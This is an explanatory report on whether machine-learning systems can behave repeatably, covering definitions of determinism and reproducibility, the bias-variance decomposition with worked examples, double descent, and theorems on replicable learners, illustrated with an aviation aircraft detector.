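# Can a learning system behave in a perfectly repeatable way? Determinism, variance and the limits of guarantees

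## What it means for a learning system to repeat itself

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. To build a program that tells aeroplanes from clouds, developers label many pictures of both and run a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers mostly match the labels. Programs built this way read medical scans, steer vehicles and answer questions in ordinary language. Their users, and the authorities who license them, often want them to behave the same way every time, as people expect of ordinary machines. Whether anyone can guarantee this depends on what "the same" covers. Developers can achieve some kinds of sameness down to the last stored digit, but mathematicians have proved that other kinds cannot be achieved. The hardest cases are systems that work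 in surroundings nobody has fully described in advance.

### From data to a frozen model

Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed a system that finds other aircraft in images from a camera on the nose of a plane. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the system. The camera takes 12-megapixel images, and conventional software cuts each one into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, turns each tile into a set of boxes around possible aircraft. Each box has a confidence between 0 and 1 for each of five categories (fixed-wing, rotorcraft, drone, unknown and no object), and the system assigns it the category with the highest confidence. A tracker, which is also conventional software,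 then joins the boxes from successive images into one track for each aircraft in view.

The network's adjustable numbers are its weights, and a detector for this job can have on the order of 100 million of them. The chain of operations together with its weights is the *model*. EASA defines a model in its March 2024 guidance as a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs.

*Training* is the search for good weights. The training program runs a batch of labelled images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the difference, and makes those changes. It then repeats this with the next batch, perhaps millions of times. The starting weights and the order of the images are random. Training often also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that the result does not depend too heavily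 on any one part.

Most of this chance is artificial. A random number generator computes a long sequence of numbers from a single starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. A developer who records the seed can therefore replay the random choices of a training run, at least in principle. But the seed is only one of the things that affect the result. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the factors that jointly determine how a trained model behaves: the training code, the data, the settings (including seeds), the random numbers the run actually drew, the software down to the compiler version, the hardware, and the resulting weights. The random numbers are listed separately because, in a run spread over many machines, they depend on how the work is scheduled as well as on the seed. The list for conventional software is much shorter. EASA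 and Daedalean wrote in a report quoted by Aviation Today (2021) that "unlike compilation of code into a binary, the whole training process influences the output".

When training ends, developers usually freeze the model, meaning they stop changing its weights. They then move it from the training computers to the machine that will run it, here a computer on board the aircraft. Each input to the frozen model is a *query*; for the aircraft detector, a query is one tile. Some systems instead keep adjusting their weights from the data they receive in use, which EASA calls online learning. Cima and colleagues rule this out for their detector.

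### Five questions about sameness

Someone who asks whether the aircraft detector "behaves the same way every time" could have any of five things in mind.

| What happens again | The question | Held fixed | Redrawn or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same input | Does the frozen detector give the same output for the same tile? | Weights, input, internal state, software, hardware | Nothing on purpose |
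| Same data, same seed | Does a second training run give the same model? | Data, code, settings, seed | Timing and scheduling inside the computers |
| Same data, new seed | Does it still give the same model, or one that behaves alike? | Data, code, settings | Starting weights, order of images, other random choices |
| New sample of data | Do pictures from a fresh set of comparable flights lead to the same model? | Code, settings, the kind of flight; sometimes the seed | The individual pictures |
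| New conditions | Does the detector behave the same in a different sky, or after further learning? | At most the weights | The environment, the model, or both |

A mathematical function has one value for each input, but a computer only approximates the function, so the top row is not trivial. Cima and colleagues note that running a network's floating-point operations in a different order can change the result through rounding, and they expect the training computers and the flight computer to implement the same operations differently. How much this matters depends on the tile. One of their sample outputs gives 0.9 for fixed-wing and 0.05 for rotorcraft, and no plausible rounding error would change the category. Another gives 0.45 for each, so the last digit could decide what the system reports. Chatbots' answers also vary because they usually pick their words partly at random. *Answer variance*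 is the variation in one fixed model's answers when someone repeats the same query.

We can test whether training is repeatable by running it twice with the same data and seed, then comparing the two files of weights. If they agree in every stored digit, the models are *bitwise identical*, which is the strictest form of sameness.

Comparing weights is not a useful test when the seed changes. Two networks that start from different random weights will end with different weights, which doesn't matter if they put the same boxes around the same aircraft. "The same" therefore has to refer to behaviour, and anyone who uses the term has to say how closely the runs must match. They might require equal accuracy over a thousand images or, much more strictly, the same verdict on each image. Differences between runs that share their data but not their random choices are called *training-run variance*.

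If Daedalean had flown its camera on other days, over similar country and in similar weather, the training pictures would all have been different, though they would have come from the same kind of source. The spread among models trained on such different samples is called *data variance*. EASA uses a related term, the stability of a learning algorithm, for the requirement that the model should not change much when the training data change a little. Theorists have also closely studied a more ambitious requirement, that two fresh samples should usually lead to exactly the same model if both runs share a seed.

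New conditions are the loosest case, and they can arise in two ways. The weights may stay frozen while the pictures in use stop resembling the pictures in training, which is called *distribution shift*, or the model itself may change because it keeps learning. Engineers try to contain distribution shift with an *operational design domain*, the stated range of conditions within which a system is meant to work. The operating limits that Cima and colleagues propose for the detector include a minimum height of 300 feet above the ground, a pitch angle within 30 degrees either way, and daylight from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset. Such a list covers insects smeared on the lens only if somebody thought to include them. EASA uses the term *novelty* for data that satisfy every listed limit but would have fallen outside a complete list. An *open environment* is one for which nobody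 can complete the list.

For systems that keep learning, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* to treat each update that the system retains as a repair, give it its own version number, and test again after it. In their view, evidence about the old version expires when the model changes. Under this approach, the versions before and after an update count as two systems, and the engineer has to compare them instead of asking whether one system still behaves as it did.

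### Deterministic, repeatable, predictable, correct

People arguing about whether a learning system is repeatable often use four terms interchangeably, but a system can have any one of the properties they name and lack some of the others.

A system is *deterministic* if the same input, internal state and conditions always produce the same output. EASA's definition mentions only identical inputs and identical outputs, but the tracker in the aircraft detector shows why it helps to include the state. When a new box appears, the tracker opens a tentative track and leaves it out of the output until the track is confirmed. If confirmation takes two detections, an engineer who feeds in the same picture twice will see no aircraft in the first output and one in the second. The outputs differ because the tracker's state changed, not because of randomness. If the engineer reset the tracker and fed in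 the picture again, the output would again show no aircraft.

*Repeatable* is a looser word. A system is repeatable if it behaves the same when somebody does something again, but the exact meaning depends on what is repeated, what stays fixed and how close the results must be. Suppose a detector reports a confidence of 0.9000001 for fixed-wing on one run and 0.9000002 on the next. Its category is repeatable, but its confidence is not bitwise identical. A pilot will care only about the category, while an engineer looking for a hardware fault may care about the last digit.

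A system is *predictable* if an observer can foresee what it will do. EASA defines predictability as the degree to which a correct quantitative forecast of a system's state is possible, and lists lack of information and excessive complexity among the things that limit it. Both apply to a frozen network. Suppose an engineer is asked which category a detector will report for a photograph of a paraglider trailing a banner, a kind of image absent from the training data. The weights and the pixels already determine the output, but with 100 million weights the engineer's only dependable method is to run the network. (Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until forecasts fail, are the classic example of determinism without predictability.) Conversely, a random process can be predictable in aggregate. Nobody can foresee a single throw of a fair die, but about 1,000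 of 6,000 throws will be sixes.

Repeatability is also different from correctness. Cima and colleagues reproduce a demonstration image in which the detector has found several aircraft but has also boxed some things that are not aircraft. If the frozen network is deterministic, running it on that image again will produce the same false boxes every time. In statistical terms, the error is then all bias (the gap between the average output and the right answer) and no variance (the scatter of outputs around their own average). Because every run agrees, the mistake can be found only by comparing the output with the right answer.

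People have to decide what counts as correct. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. For systems that write out their reasoning, they count a right answer reached by invalid steps as a failure. They also count it as a success when a system declines to answer because its reasoning is incomplete.

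Determinism also does not ensure that similar pictures produce similar outputs. A pilot needs this because a camera in flight practically never takes the same picture twice. EASA calls this property the stability of the model and writes it as a condition on the function *f* that the model computes: if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε. In words, two inputs that differ by less than some small amount δ must give outputs that differ by less than some small amount ε. A perfectly deterministic network can violate this condition. It may report an aeroplane in one frame and empty sky in the next, after a change too slight for a person to notice, and it will give the same two outputs whenever somebody replays those frames.

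### "Reproducible" and "replicable"

The scientific literature also describes sameness with the words "reproducibility" and "replicability", but defines them inconsistently. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) begins with "Reproducibility is a confused terminology" and sorts rival definitions by what each one keeps the same: the investigators, the code, the hardware or the data. In one of those definitions, reproducibility requires changes and replicability avoids them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional body for computer scientists, now uses nearly the opposite definitions. It counts a result as reproduced if another team obtains it with the original team's code and data, and as replicated if the other team develops everything independently. ACM recently swapped its definitions of the two words to match usage in other sciences, as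 *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions from six contexts and finds them incompatible.

The terminology also changed in the theory of learning. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) called an algorithm "reproducible" if it very probably returns the same output from two samples of data when its internal randomness is the same. A year later, *Stability is Stable* (2023) kept the mathematics but changed the name to "replicable", because the data are new. For experiments, Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues recommend three terms in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023): repeatability when researchers rerun their own experiment, reproducibility when outsiders rerun it with the original data and set-up, and replicability when the data or the set-up are new. This split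 is sensible, but it was designed for research teams, and who runs a detector doesn't affect whether it gives the same output.

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines repeatability by a list of conditions that stay the same, such as procedure, operators, measuring system and place. JCGM notes that the term "repeatability condition" applies only with respect to a specified set of conditions. For reproducibility, where the conditions vary, JCGM asks that a specification list which conditions changed and which did not, as far as is practical.

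The rest of this report follows that habit. Each use of "repeatable" comes with a statement of what happens again and what stays fixed. "Replicable" is used only in the term *replicable learner*, which means a learning algorithm that usually returns the same model from two independent samples of data when the two runs share their internal random numbers. In practice, this means sharing a seed, as *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) notes. "Reproducible" appears only in titles and quotations.

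### Why people want repeatability

Different people need different kinds of repeatability from the table. A tester needs the frozen model to give the same answers today as it did yesterday, because otherwise a passed test only shows how the model behaved yesterday. A programmer investigating a fault wants to reproduce it, and if the fault arose in training, that means repeating the run with the same data and seed. After a collision, investigators would want to run the same model on the recorded images, with the tracker in the same state, and see it miss the same aircraft. Auditors may also want to rebuild the model bit for bit, which Hatta argues would let an outsider check that the published weights came from the published data and code.

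Fairness requires a different kind of repeatability. If a bank uses a model to score loan applications, two people with identical files have a claim to the same answer, and it isn't obvious that they lose that claim if the bank retrains the model with a new seed between their applications.

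## What the bias-variance decomposition says about repeatability

When a bank retrains its scoring model between two applications, the new model may score an applicant wrongly, and it may give a different score from the old model. The bias-variance decomposition accounts for both problems in one sum. It is an algebraic identity that holds for any learning system, so it doesn't imply that a system must give up accuracy to become repeatable, although people often read it that way. Other theorems do establish such a tradeoff, but only for some problems and only for one kind of variance.

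### The derivation, with a small example

A program receives four readings of a quantity whose true value is 2. The readings have independent random errors with mean zero and variance 4, so a typical error is about 2. To train, the program averages the readings and multiplies the result by a fixed factor *L*. The resulting number is the trained model. Averaging four independent readings divides their variance by four, so the mean has variance 1. Retraining means taking four new readings and repeating the calculation.

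Write *t* for the true value, *h* for the model's answer, and *m* for the average of *h* over every training the developer might have carried out. Someone now takes a new reading, *y*, and compares it with the model's answer. The error has three pieces:

y − h = (y − t) + (t − m) + (m − h)

Here y − t is the noise in the new reading, t − m is the bias (with its sign reversed), and m − h is the gap between this particular model and the average one. Squaring the sum gives the square of each piece, plus twice the product of each pair. When we average over everything random, the products disappear. The bias is a fixed number and the other two pieces average zero, so any product that contains the bias averages zero. The product of y − t and m − h also averages zero, because the noise in the new reading is independent of the four old readings. That leaves

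E[(y − h)²] = (m − t)² + E[(h − m)²] + E[(y − t)²]

where E stands for the average. In words, expected squared error equals squared bias plus variance plus irreducible noise.

The average covers both the training (the four readings and any random choices the program makes) and the new reading. For a system with many possible inputs, such as the aircraft detector, statisticians calculate the sum for each input and then average over the inputs. Bias and variance in this sense describe a training procedure rather than a trained model, because they depend on all the models the procedure could produce, of which the developer will probably build only one.

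In the example, the noise term is 4 for every *L*, because no model can predict the error in a future reading. It's simpler to leave that term out and measure error against the true value. The average answer is 2*L*, so the squared bias is (2*L* − 2)². The variance is *L*².

| *L* | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Chance that two retrainings land within 0.5 of each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
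| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 52% |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The last column assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The difference between two independent trainings then has variance 2*L*², which determines the percentages.

Plain averaging (*L* = 1) has no bias, but it isn't the most accurate choice here. Shrinking the answer by a fifth (*L* = 0.8) adds 0.16 to the squared bias and removes 0.36 from the variance, which gives the lowest total error of any factor. A developer would have to know the true value to find this out. If the true value were 10, the same factor would give a total error of 4.64, far worse than plain averaging.

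As *L* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the system becomes more repeatable and less accurate. At *L* = 0 the program answers 0 for any readings, so all retrained models agree. Any system can therefore be perfectly repeatable when retrained on new data if it ignores that data. Requiring retrained models to agree is of little use without also requiring accuracy, so theorists who study replicable learners require both.

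### Data and seeds

The program so far makes no random choices. Suppose it now uses a seed to pick two of the four readings and averages only those (with *L* = 1). This wastes data, but as in real training, the result depends on the seed as well as the data. The mean of two readings has variance 4/2 = 2, twice the variance of the mean of all four.

Statisticians can trace that variance to its sources with the law of total variance. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, write it as

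Var(h) = E_S[Var_O(h | S)] + Var_S(E_O[h | S])

where *S* is the training sample and *O* stands for the random choices made in training. To get the first term, hold the data fixed, vary the seed, measure the scatter, and average that scatter over many data sets. This is the training-run variance. To get the second, replace each data set's models by their average over all seeds, and measure how much that average moves from one data set to the next. This is the data variance. In the example, models that share four readings scatter around the mean of those four, with variance 1 on average. The mean of the four itself has variance 1 from one set of readings to the next. The total is 2, half from each source.

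That even split depends on whether the data or the seed is held fixed first, as Adlam and Pennington (2020) point out in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Someone could just as well start with the seed. If the seed always picks the first and third readings, the answer still has variance 2 over new data. The average answer over all data sets is 2 for every seed, so the seed now accounts for none of the variance. The program and the total variance are the same, but all of the variance is now attributed to the data.

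Adlam and Pennington avoid the ambiguity by splitting the variance into three parts: one due to the data alone, one due to the seed alone, and one due to the two together. In the example the parts are 1, 0 and 1. The seed's own part is 0 because the seed only selects among readings, and the selection matters only because the readings differ. The joint part can be large in more realistic models too. In *What Causes the Test Error?*, Lin and Dobriban (2020) found that in certain two-layer networks it is often larger than the part due to either source alone. "Training-run variance", as used here, includes the joint part, since it means the scatter that remains when the data stay fixed.

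A developer can make training repeatable by removing its randomness, but the results can still vary with the training data. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes a method that computes the starting weights from a formula, fixes the order of the data, and uses only deterministic operations on the graphics processor. Independent runs on the same data produced bitwise identical models. Training on different portions of the data still gave different results, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.012 when a seed determined the order of the data and 0.031 when a formula set the order instead.

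Both figures come from only three portions of data, so the increase may be due to chance. But the small example shows how it could be real. If the seed is removed and the program always uses the first two readings, its training-run variance falls from 1 to 0 and its data variance rises from 1 to 2, so the total stays the same.

### Freezing a model

Suppose the developer goes back to plain averaging, gets four readings with a mean of 3.1, and freezes the model there. The model now answers 3.1 every time, with an error of 1.1. Freezing removes the scatter but doesn't reduce the expected squared error, which is 1 before the developer takes the readings, whether or not they plan to freeze the model. With normal noise, about 32% of models frozen this way are permanently off by more than 1.

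Whether the error of 1.1 counts as variance or bias depends on what is redrawn. It is an instance of variance if we imagine retraining the model. If we keep using the one frozen model, its answers have no variance and the 1.1 is all bias, like the false boxes that the aircraft detector draws again on every replay of the same image. Researchers have also applied the decomposition to a fixed language model, redrawing only the random choice of words.

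Freezing matters more when there are many copies. Suppose a manufacturer ships 1,000 instruments. If each one learns from its own four readings, about 320 will be off by more than 1, but some will be too high and others too low, so their errors will largely cancel in an average across the fleet. If the manufacturer trains one model and copies it, either all 1,000 will be off by more than 1 or none will. The expected number of bad instruments is the same in both cases. The copied fleet is much easier to test, because comparing one instrument's output with the right answer reveals a fault shared by all of them, and one correction fixes every unit. But if nobody makes that comparison, the fault remains in all 1,000.

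Fixing a seed selects one training run out of the many that could have happened. Unless the developer has tested several runs and kept the best, there is no reason to expect it to be better than average.

### Averaging several models

Averaging repeated runs reduces the expected error. Suppose the program that picks two of four readings runs ten times on the same readings, each time with a new seed, and reports the mean of its ten answers. The variance falls from 2 to 1.1. A thousand runs would bring it to 1.001, but no number of runs could bring it below 1, because every run uses the same four readings.

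Adlam and Pennington give a general rule for how averaging reduces variance. Averaging over several seeds divides the part of the variance due to the seed alone by the number of seeds, and averaging over several independent data sets divides the part due to the data alone by the number of data sets. The part due to both jointly is divided by the product of the two numbers. Most developers have no spare data sets, so they often resample the one they have, which is called bagging. Because the resamples overlap, the gain is smaller than fresh data would give.

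Averaging does not change the bias. If *L* is 0.5, the mean of a million retrained models will be very close to 1, but the true value is 2. Averaging also takes more computation, since every query has to go through all the models. Still, it lowers variance without adding bias, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives this as one reason for calling "trade-off" a misnomer.

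### When a tradeoff is unavoidable

Multiplying by *L* reduces the data variance only by adding bias. A cleverer method might seem able to avoid the price. For problems with a single unknown number, the Cramér-Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, limits what any method can do:

V(t) ≥ (1 + B′(t))² / F(t)

V(t) is the method's variance when the true value is *t*. B′(t) is the rate at which its bias changes with *t*. F(t) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring true values. For the four readings with normal noise, F is 1. The shrinking program has bias (*L* − 1)*t*, so B′ is *L* − 1 and the bound is *L*². The program's variance is also *L*², so no other method with the same bias can have a lower variance.

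The bound depends on the slope of the bias, not its size, so it does not rule out a program that always answers 2. That program's bias has slope −1, which makes the bound zero. The program has no variance, and it has no bias when the truth happens to be 2, but it is wrong for every other true value. The tradeoff constrains a method only when the method has to work over a range of possible truths.

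Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, build on this with inequalities that compare different possible true values and don't need the slope. In the example, suppose the true value might lie anywhere from 2 to 6, and the developer wants a bias of at most 0.5 at both ends. The average answer then has to rise by at least 3 as the true value rises by 4. According to one of the inequalities, the square of the rise in the average answer can't exceed the square of the rise in the true value times *V*, the largest variance in that range. So 9 ≤ 16*V*, and for some true value in the range the variance is at least 0.56, whatever the method. This is because an answer can only follow the true value by following the data, which contain noise.

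More data relaxes this limit. With 400 readings instead of four, the plain average is still unbiased and its variance is 0.01. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber note that problems with a small, fixed number of unknowns typically don't have the troublesome kind of tradeoff, because they have many observations for each unknown.

The harder case is an unknown curve, such as the temperature at every moment of a day, recovered from a noisy record. A program can estimate the curve at one moment by averaging the record over a window around that moment. If the window has half-width *h* and the amount of data is *n*, the variance is 1/(2*nh*), so a wide window gives steady answers. But the curve may bend within the window, and the worst bias grows in proportion to *h*^β, where β measures how smooth the curve is. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber proved that, for any method, the worst bias raised to the power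 1/β, times the worst variance, is at least some constant divided by *n*. They exclude methods with a worst bias of 1 or more, which are of little interest. If β is 1, halving the permitted bias doubles the lower bound on the worst variance.

The result covers neural networks of any size because it covers every method, but its strength depends on the problem. In some problems that Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber study, the tradeoff holds only in the worst case. In others, where most of the unknowns are zero, a method can reach the best possible error rate with a variance far smaller than its squared bias.

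### Where the textbook curve fails

Textbooks usually present a different tradeoff, which EASA refers to in its guidance but which does not always hold. In this tradeoff, bias falls and variance rises as developers make a model more complex, and total error follows a U-shaped curve with the best model at the bottom. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) separates this claim about complexity from the decomposition, which holds for any estimator.

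For neural networks, the claim goes back to Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat, who wrote in 1992 that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Their measurements were convincing for simpler methods but not for networks. Neal and colleagues re-examined the 1992 experiments and found that the measured variance did not simply rise with the number of units, and that Geman and his co-authors had attributed this to training that failed to converge.

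Neal and colleagues repeated the measurement with modern networks, each with a single layer of hidden units. They drew 50 resampled training sets of handwritten digits and trained 50 networks at every width (the number of hidden units). Bias and variance both fell as the networks got wider, even when the training set had only 100 images. On two collections of photographs, they also split the variance by source. Data variance rose slowly with width and then levelled off, while training-run variance fell once the networks had more parameters than they needed. Wide networks therefore depended less on the seed. Adding layers did not have the same effect on variance as adding width.

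Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured total error on new data without splitting it into bias and variance. They trained models on 10,000 images of digits and varied the number of adjustable parameters. The error followed the textbook U at first, then climbed to a peak at about 10,000 parameters, where the model had just enough parameters to fit every training image exactly. Beyond the peak, the error fell below the bottom of the U, a pattern they called double descent.

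Their explanation also helps with repeatability. At the peak there is barely one way to fit all the data, and the fitted curve has to bend sharply to do it. Such a curve will bend differently when the data are different, so variance should peak there too. With more parameters there are many exact fits, and the training procedure tends to settle on a smooth one. Belkin and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting ten data points with two curves, one with 40 adjustable features and one with 4,000. The overall size of the coefficients was about 695 for the small model and about 159 for the large one.

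Adlam and Pennington confirmed this by calculation for a similar model. Its bias never rises as the network widens. Its variance grows without limit at the point where the network can first fit the data exactly, and this growth comes from the joint effect of the data and the starting weights. Averaging over either enough seeds or enough data sets removes the peak.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) made the most direct measurements in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. They divided 50,000 small photographs into random halves and trained a standard image network on each half, repeating this three times for each network width. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. Because bias was much larger than variance, total error decreased with width, without a U-shaped curve or double descent. A second descent appeared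 when they added wrong labels to the training data.

Yang and colleagues also tested networks on pictures unlike the training data. Accuracy dropped, mostly because bias increased, while variance rose only a little. The retrained copies made largely the same mistakes, so a developer who treated agreement between copies as a sign that the answer was right would have had little warning of the drop.

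A falling variance isn't always a good sign, either. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a formula for a simple kind of regression in which the data vary equally in every direction. When the number of parameters per training example, γ, is above 1, the squared bias is the squared size of the true signal times (1 − 1/γ), and the variance is the noise variance divided by (γ − 1). For a squared signal of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the variance is 10 at γ = 1.1, 1 at γ = 2 and 0.11 at γ = 10, while the squared bias rises from 0.36 to 2 to 3.6, approaching 4 as γ grows. The model ends up like the small program at *L* = 0. Its answers to new inputs shrink towards zero, and they agree because they have stopped depending on the data. The networks that Yang and colleagues measured did not do this, since their bias kept falling, but low variance alone isn't enough to distinguish the two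 cases.

Simple models can break the textbook rule too. Curth used one of the simplest methods, which answers a query by averaging the outcomes of the *k* most similar training examples. A small *k* makes for a complex model, because the answer can change abruptly from one query to the next. If the queries repeat the training inputs, the textbook rule holds, and *k* = 1 has no bias. But queries in real use are new, and even the most similar training example may be quite different. In Curth's simulation with 100 training examples, raising *k* from 1 to about 10 reduced both bias and variance. The variance is the noise variance divided by *k*. Within that range, a developer could make the method both more repeatable and more accurate by raising *k*.

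### Large models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work treats double descent as less mysterious than it seemed in 2018. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* traces it back to 1989 and reproduces it in a linear model. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* presents it as a sign that the classical intuition that extra parameters always do harm was incomplete. Double descent may also be rare in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They suggest that ordinary precautions against overfitting, such as stopping training early, smooth the peak away.

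It is less clear whether large size makes language models repeatable across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next piece of text. These probabilities became more similar early in training, then diverged sharply. They later converged again in the larger models but never did in the smaller ones. This fits the pattern of variance falling with size, at least for these probabilities. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

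*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for models with 1.3 billion parameters. Their accuracy on most standard tests varied greatly from seed to seed, even when the seed changed only the starting weights and not the order of the data. Their average success at predicting text, however, was fairly stable. The two studies are consistent, because small differences in probability can change a model's answer from right to wrong, and a test score counts only the answers. Someone who needs repeatable answers should therefore measure how much the answers vary, rather than infer it from a stable average.

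### Categories instead of numbers

The derivation relied on squared error, which suits numerical answers. The aircraft detector outputs a category, which is either right or wrong, and several rival decompositions exist for that kind of error. Pedro Domingos proposed one in 2000 that covers both kinds of error. Yang and colleagues use another for predicted probabilities.

Right-or-wrong error is different because variation between retrained models can reduce it. Suppose that for one difficult image, 60% of retrained detectors report a drone and 40% correctly report a fixed-wing aircraft. A detector picked at random is wrong 60% of the time. A majority vote among many of them is almost perfectly repeatable but almost always wrong, because it nearly always reports a drone.

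### Why determinism survives

Accuracy needs low bias, and low bias needs variance, but this doesn't prevent an accurate learning system from being deterministic. The lower bounds apply to data variance, which a program can have without making random choices. For example, plain averaging of four readings is deterministic, yet it has variance 1 because the next four readings will be different.

For squared error, randomness inside the training program is never necessary in principle. If a program uses a seed, replacing its answer with the average of its answers over all seeds makes it deterministic, leaves its bias unchanged, and gives a variance no larger than before. In the example, this turns the program that picks two readings into the one that averages all four, and the variance drops from 2 to 1. Developers keep the randomness because averaging over every seed would take far too much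 computation, and because random choices make training practical. The decomposition is an identity about error that also holds for deterministic systems, so it doesn't rule out determinism.

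## Theorems on learners that must return the same model from new data

Plain averaging returns a different model whenever its data change. Theorists have asked whether a learner could instead return exactly the same model from two separate samples from the same source. At a bank, for example, two teams with different customers' files would end up with the same scoring model, down to the last digit. No learner can guarantee this for any nontrivial problem if the two runs share no random seed. When they do share one, learners can often return the same model with high probability, but they need more data.

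### Rounding the result of coin flips

Suppose two people each flip the same fair coin 10,000 times and report the share of heads. Each share has a standard deviation of 0.005, so the two shares differ by about 0.006 on average. Both are good estimates, but they are identical less than 1% of the time.

Rounding makes the two people's reports agree for some coins but not for all. Suppose they divide the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal cells and each reports the midpoint of the cell containing their share of heads. If the true chance of heads were 0.45, both would report 0.45 practically every time, because the nearest boundary would be ten standard deviations away. But a fair coin's chance of heads, 0.5, is exactly on the boundary between two cells, so each person is equally likely to report 0.45 or 0.55, and they disagree half the time. Flipping the coin more often doesn't help, and moving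 the grid causes the same problem for different coins.

*Reproducibility in Learning* gives a better method. Before flipping, the two people agree on a random number between 0 and 0.1 and shift every boundary by that amount. Their reports then differ only if a boundary falls between their two shares. If the shares are 0.006 apart, the chance of this is 0.006/0.1, or 6%, wherever they lie on the scale. The drawback is a rounding error of up to 0.05. The two people must use the same random number because, if each picked their own, their grids would have different midpoints and their reports would almost never match.

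To reduce the chance of disagreement to 1% with the same cell width, the shares must differ by only 0.001 on average. That takes about 318,000 flips each, 32 times as many. The number of flips grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the permitted chance of disagreement, and *Reproducibility in Learning* includes a proof that no other method can do much better.

Rounding makes the reports match more often but also increases their variance. If the offset stays fixed and only the flips are new, the variance rises from 0.000025 to about 0.00028 (averaged over offsets), because the rare disagreements are now jumps of 0.1. Exact agreement and low variance are therefore separate goals. Averaging over every seed lowers variance, but here it would also average over every offset, which would restore the unrounded share and lose the agreement.

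### Three definitions

Write A(S; r) for the model that a learner A returns from a sample S when its random numbers are r. Let S₁ and S₂ be independent samples of the same size from one source of data. Russell Impagliazzo, Rex Lei, Toniann Pitassi and Jessica Sorrell, who wrote *Reproducibility in Learning*, require that for every possible source

Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

where the probability covers both samples and the shared random numbers. This is the formal definition of a replicable learner. The people with the shifted grid meet it with ρ of about 0.06.

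Bun, Livni and Moran (2020), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, had already defined *global stability*, in which the runs share nothing. A learner has global stability η if, for each source, there is some model *h* with

Pr[A(S) = h] ≥ η

The favoured model *h* may depend on the source but not on the sample. The unshifted grid achieves an η of about 1/2. For the fair coin, it returns 0.45 and 0.55 half the time each, and for most other coins it returns one answer far more often.

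*List replicability* allows several favoured models. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and Stability in Learning*, require that for each source there is a list of *k* accurate models with

Pr[A(S) is one of h₁, …, h_k] ≥ 1 − δ

for a δ as small as the user likes, given enough data. The unshifted grid has a list of two. The smallest *k* that works for a problem, at every level of accuracy, is the problem's *list replicability number*.

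Chase and colleagues proved that the best possible η is 1/*k*, where *k* is this number. In one direction, a learner that nearly always returns one of *k* models must return at least one of them about 1/*k* of the time. In the other direction, they run a globally stable learner on many separate batches of data and keep a model that comes up often and makes few errors on further data. At most *k* models can each have a probability above 1/(*k* + 1), so the list of models they might keep is short. The best guarantee for a problem can therefore be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with no values in between.

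### Why no single answer can dominate

*List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that no program can accurately estimate a coin's chance of heads and, for every coin, return one particular answer at least two-thirds of the time. Suppose a program could do this from 10,000 flips, with an error of at most 0.05, and call the answer it returns at least two-thirds of the time the coin's favoured answer. The proof uses a row of coins whose chance of heads rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 1/100,000. Moving from one coin to the next changes the probability of the program returning any given answer by at most 0.1. The first coin's favoured answer therefore has a probability of at least 56% for the second coin, whose own favoured answer has a probability of at least two-thirds. These add up to more than 100%, so the two answers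 must be the same. The same argument applies to every neighbouring pair, so all the coins share one favoured answer, which can't be within 0.05 of both 0.3 and 0.7.

The most likely answer has to change somewhere along the line, and at that point the old and new answers are about equally likely, so neither can have a probability much above 1/2. Hopkins and Moran (2025) note in *The Role of Randomness in Stability* that this cap of 1/2 applies to every non-trivial statistical task when the runs share no randomness.

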